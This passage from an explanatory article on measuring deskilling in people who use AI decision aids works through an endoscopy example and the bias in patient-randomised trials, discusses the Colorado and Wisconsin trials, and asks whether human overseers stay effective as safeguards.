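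| Endoscopist's earlier examinations | Current examination | Patients in whom she finds a growth |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 30% |
| Without AI | With AI | 38% |
| With AI | With AI | 35% |
| With AI | Without AI | 25% |

The immediate effect is the change in an endoscopist's performance when she first uses the AI, here a gain of 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change in how well she works with the AI once she is used to it, here a loss of 3 points, perhaps because she has stopped looking carefully herself. The global effect is the sum of these, a gain of 5 points, and is the difference between always having the AI and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between her performance after she loses the AI and that of an endoscopist who never had it, here a loss of 5 points.

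An experiment with a single short session measures roughly the immediate effect, so in this example it would show a gain of 8 points, although the hospital's eventual gain would be 5. A longer trial that gives only some endoscopists the AI would correctly measure the 5-point gain. But it would not measure the 25%, which the hospital would discover only when the software stopped working.

Trials that randomise patients instead of endoscopists can be even more misleading. Each endoscopist then uses the AI for some patients and not for others. If this exposure were enough to change her habits, the trial would compare 35% with 25% and report a gain of 10 points, twice the true figure, because using the AI had made her worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically and in simulations that this design produces biased estimates when people come to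 rely too much on an algorithm, grow tired of its alerts, or even gradually learn when to trust it.

Both the Colorado trial and the Wisconsin bail trial used this design. In Colorado, the same pool of social workers judged families with and without the score, so if using the tool had made them worse at judging families without it, the 29% fall in injuries would overstate the tool's benefit. Grimon and Mills divided the trial into three periods and found no sign that workers had learned from the tool, but they were mainly checking whether workers had improved. In Wisconsin, a test showed no evidence that seeing earlier scores affected the judge's later decisions, although Wang and Baiocchi note that its designers thought it might be too weak to detect such an effect.

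Their solution is to randomise when people start and stop using the AI. Some endoscopists would have it throughout, some would never have it, some would get it on different dates, and others would lose it on different dates. In any month, a researcher could then compare those who had just lost it with those who never had it, to measure the skilling effect directly. Each comparison uses only some of the endoscopists, however, so a hospital that wants only the global effect could get a more precise answer from a simpler trial. The method also assumes that one person's use of the algorithm doesn't affect a colleague's decisions, which would be hard to defend for Colorado's teams.

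Wang and Baiocchi offer a way to measure lost skill but no evidence that it is common. If it is common, it weakens the case for keeping people as a safeguard, because they will catch fewer mistakes the longer they work with the algorithm. If a harmful fault occurs every five years, the lender in the example needs its officer to catch at least 40% of the resulting mistakes. An officer who once caught 43% and now catches 30% is no longer worth keeping as a safeguard.

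The right to override doesn't remedy lost skill either. The Polish endoscopists made their own decisions throughout, and if they did lose skill, it was from seeing the AI's marks every day. Practice without the recommendation presumably maintains skill. The lender could hide the model's output in a random 5% of applications, or 50 a month. Its officer gets 78% right by herself and 83% with the model, so she would make two or three fewer correct decisions a month. The lender could also use these applications to check whether she was getting worse. Fifty a month may be too few, since it is unknown how much practice is enough.
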